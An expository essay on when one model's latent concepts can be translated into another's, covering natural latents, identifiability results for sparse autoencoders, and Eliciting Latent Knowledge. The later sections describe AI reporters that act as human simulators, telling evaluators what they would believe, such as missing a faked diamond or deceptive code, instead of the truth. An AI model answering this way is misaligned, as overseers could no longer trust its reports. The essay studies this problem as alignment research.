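Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observables, which the agents can measure, and latent variables, which they infer. For example, both might measure two well-separated portions of a gas in a sealed container. Alice explains the measurements by the gas's temperature, and Bob by the average energy of its molecules. They assign the same probability to every set of measurements, but, as Quine argued about translation, such agreement doesn't determine which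 latent variables their models contain. Alice wants to know when her latent variable must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

The answer depends on two conditions. Call the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the latent variable $\Lambda$.

- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
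- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions. A detailed measurement of either portion gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion don't help us predict those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both a natural latent.

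A variable can meet one condition without the other. The temperature together with the position of every molecule in the left portion mediates, but it isn't redundant because nobody could work it out from the right portion. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant except very close to that temperature, but it doesn't mediate, because if that is all we know, finding the left portion at 80 degrees still changes what we expect of the right.

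### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that is redundant across them. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ is redundant. Given $\Lambda$, the observables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if both are constant. So once $\Lambda$ is fixed, $\Lambda'$ is fixed. Informally, the mediator contains all the information that the two portions of gas share, and a redundant variable consists entirely of shared information.

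So if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is a function of his. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, if Alice's variable mediates, she can guarantee that it is a function of whichever mediating variable Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. It must be natural because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally use $X_2$, so her variable must also be a function of $X_2$, and therefore satisfies the redundancy condition. Without the assumption that Alice's variable mediates, she could meet the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of any variable but is useless to translate.

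### A coin and a majority

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. The result of a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a known result has zero.

In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches. The two majorities have a substantial chance of differing only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In those cases the majority is close to a fair coin flip, so the average uncertainty about one batch's majority given the other batch should be around 0.06 bits. The exact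 calculation gives 0.058.

The approximate version of the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. A more careful calculation halves this bound. The majority has an entropy of about one bit before any flips, so knowing the bias removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

The majority can't be translated back into the bias, because a majority of heads is consistent with a bias of 0.6 and with one of 0.9.

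### How much the premises demand

Two systems rarely make exactly the same predictions, and the guarantee can fail when they differ slightly. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* gives the example of a channel that carries a million bits. The output copies the input if the channel works and is unrelated to it if the channel is broken. Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection between input and output. Both variables meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's million-bit variable cannot be computed from Bob's empty one.

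Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. That is small compared with a million, but it seems odd to call their predictions close when they disagree about almost every message. The post suggests that another measure might be better, and a commenter doubts that a language model's training data and a person's experience differ in this way. A partial remedy is to require that a variable stay natural when the weights in a mixture of models change. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, such a variable is approximately natural for each model in the mixture. Neither variable in the channel example would meet this requirement.

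Exact natural latents are rare even when predictions match perfectly. The equation $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ requires a rule without exceptions connecting the observables. If every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is possible, however unlikely, the equation holds only when both functions equal the same constant.

Approximate guarantees are weakest for rare properties. A property that holds in one case in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, so Bob's variable could satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits while containing no information about that property. Translating a rare but important concept, as "deception" may be, would require a far tighter bound.

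The theorem also covers only latent variables that the observables determine, at least approximately. An earlier version of the theory did not require this. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a natural latent exists under the looser definition, one that the observables determine also exists, but the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem remains open.

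### From Bob to a neural network

The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into at least two parts. For an image network, the parts might be the left and right halves of a photograph of one animal. Either half is usually enough to recognise a cat, so "cat" is nearly redundant. "Cat" doesn't mediate between the halves, because even among cats, ginger fur in one half makes ginger fur in the other more likely. The central theorem requires the network's variable to mediate, but not the human concept.

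That variable would have to account for fur colour, lighting and everything else the two halves share, so it is more likely to be a whole layer's activity than a single feature. The theorem would then guarantee only that some function of the layer's activity gives "cat", which is much the same as what a successful probe establishes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the function is linear or that an SAE will have a "cat" feature.

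The function might not be usable. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, the temperature would still be a function of his variable, but nobody without the key could compute it.

Exact translation preserves inferences based on inclusion. If every cat in the shared distribution is an animal, and both concepts are exactly redundant, the same is true of their translations. But the agents agree only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. If these don't include whether the container bursts, Alice may infer from a high temperature that it will, and Bob may not. The premises also leave out interventions, so Bob's model might contain the information about temperature without using it to predict anything else.

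When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, one of the pair replied that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably deeply confused. For labelling features, the theory is therefore mainly useful for clarifying what a guarantee would require.

One extension deals with concepts at different levels of generality. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat in which a model has many latent variables, each contributing to its own subset of the observables. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a variable for the average size of animals. Alice's other variable is the average size of cats, and Bob's is the difference between cats and animals in general. Either of these variables can be computed from the other, but only by also using the average for all animals. For models that divide up the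 information without duplication, condensation guarantees this kind of translation, which uses a variable and the more general ones above it. The conditions for a perfect case are again strict, because a single observation has to determine every latent variable that contributes to it.

### Recovering latent variables up to a linear map

Identifiability theory, which studies when data determine a model's latent variables, can guarantee a much simpler translation, but only by assuming more about the world and about training. Klindt and colleagues build on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. Suppose a list of latent variables $z$ produces each image through some complicated function $g$. A network $f$ turns the image into an activation vector, and a linear classifier uses the vector to name the image's class. Under the theorem's conditions, there is a matrix $A$ such that

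$$f(g(z)) = A z .$$

The network has then undone the complicated function, but its neurons still mix the latent variables in fixed proportions. If the latent variables are an animal's size $s$ and furriness $r$, one neuron might compute $s + r$ and another $s - r$. Neither neuron tracks size alone, but half their sum equals size, so a linear probe could read size from them. A linear map can translate between two networks that recover the same variables in this way. However, whether one neuron fires whenever another does may be unrelated to whether one property implies the other.

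The conditions are strict:

- The data come from latent variables that lie on a sphere and form clusters.
- Training finds the best possible solution, the global minimum of the classification loss, with a continuous network.
- The activation vector has exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables.

Superposition violates the last condition because it involves more features than dimensions. Klindt and colleagues propose handling this with sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. If at most $K$ of $N$ latent variables are active at once, an $M$-dimensional vector can be enough to recover them when $M$ exceeds a constant times $K \log(N/K)$. With a million latent variables and 100 active at a time, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 920, so a layer of a few thousand neurons might suffice, depending on the constant. Recovery is then unique up to the order and scale of the variables.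 That would give one feature for each latent variable, but the features would still be unnamed.

In practice, finding the best sparse code is computationally hard, and the simple encoder of a standard SAE can't always do it. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this may be why SAEs trained on the same activations disagree. They also acknowledge that assuming a true set of latent variables behind the data is controversial. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) adds that arbitrarily small departures from the assumptions can break some identifiability results.

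Even perfect recovery wouldn't show which concepts are bound together. If a network simply added the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle beside a red square would give the same sum as a red triangle beside a blue square.

### Training a network to translate

Even if a translation exists, someone still has to find it. One approach is to train a second network to read the first network's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to do this and used it for tasks such as uncovering the hidden instructions in another model's prompt. A researcher can check such an answer against the prompt, but it is harder to get reliable answers to questions that nobody can check.

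Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), using an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, but some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor must represent the swap in some way to predict the footage accurately, so the researchers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

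Ideally, the reporter translates the predictor's variables into human concepts. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The reporter would use the predictor's variables to locate the diamond, then work out which description applies. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator. A human simulator instead takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

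| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A skilled thief leaves a fake | diamond | yes | no | yes |

The researchers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the right answer, such as those in the first two rows. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so they have the same training loss and the data can't distinguish them. Including the third row would make training favour the human simulator, because the person's answer there is wrong and the simulator matches it.

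Better data helps only up to a point. Someone could secretly plan a way to tamper with the camera and then label the result correctly, and a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get that example wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still answer correctly. It would fail only on tricks that depend on something people don't understand, and nobody can label those correctly. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, but the predictor might still learn things faster than the assistants could explain them. In the worst case, the most accurate model of the world has no variable for "diamond".

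Natural latents don't help in the case of the skilled thief. The theorem covers only concepts that each observable determines, and the camera's images are the same whether the diamond is real or fake.

### The impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI system's model of the world. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. Their version of the human simulator, the evaluation simulator, always gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

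One of the paper's main results is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. The proof relies on some technical restrictions, including that the system's answer affects nothing except its reward.

The second result covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training data, but would miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive. A system that aims to give the engineer's label would perform perfectly in training, as would one that aims to give the correct label. A training strategy that selects only for optimal performance in training may produce the first system, so it can't guarantee an honest one.

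Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so they don't address the problem of translating between different concepts. Even if every label had an agreed meaning, the reward alone couldn't guarantee honest answers.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, because the rewards treat the two systems identically. But the theorem doesn't estimate how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and may happen to favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth does encourage honesty wherever the evaluator can recognise the truth. They suggest using interpretability methods to provide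 feedback, since such feedback wouldn't depend on the system's behaviour alone.

### Using more than the answers

Christiano and colleagues had already looked for ways to favour the direct translator. They considered penalising complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, even defining "person" could be very complicated. They were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to compute from scratch what a person would believe. They left open the possibility that this would work if the training questions were hard enough.

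The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, which seems to directly target the difference between the two reporters. However, a bad reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's variables but not on what they represent.

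A researcher could run a more specific test with an interchange intervention, changing the predictor's variable for the diamond's location while keeping the predicted footage the same. This should change a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's. But the researcher first has to find that variable, and can only look for it in cases where people know where the diamond is. In those cases, "the diamond is in the room" and "a person would think the diamond is in the room" are either both true or both false, so the search could find a variable for either.
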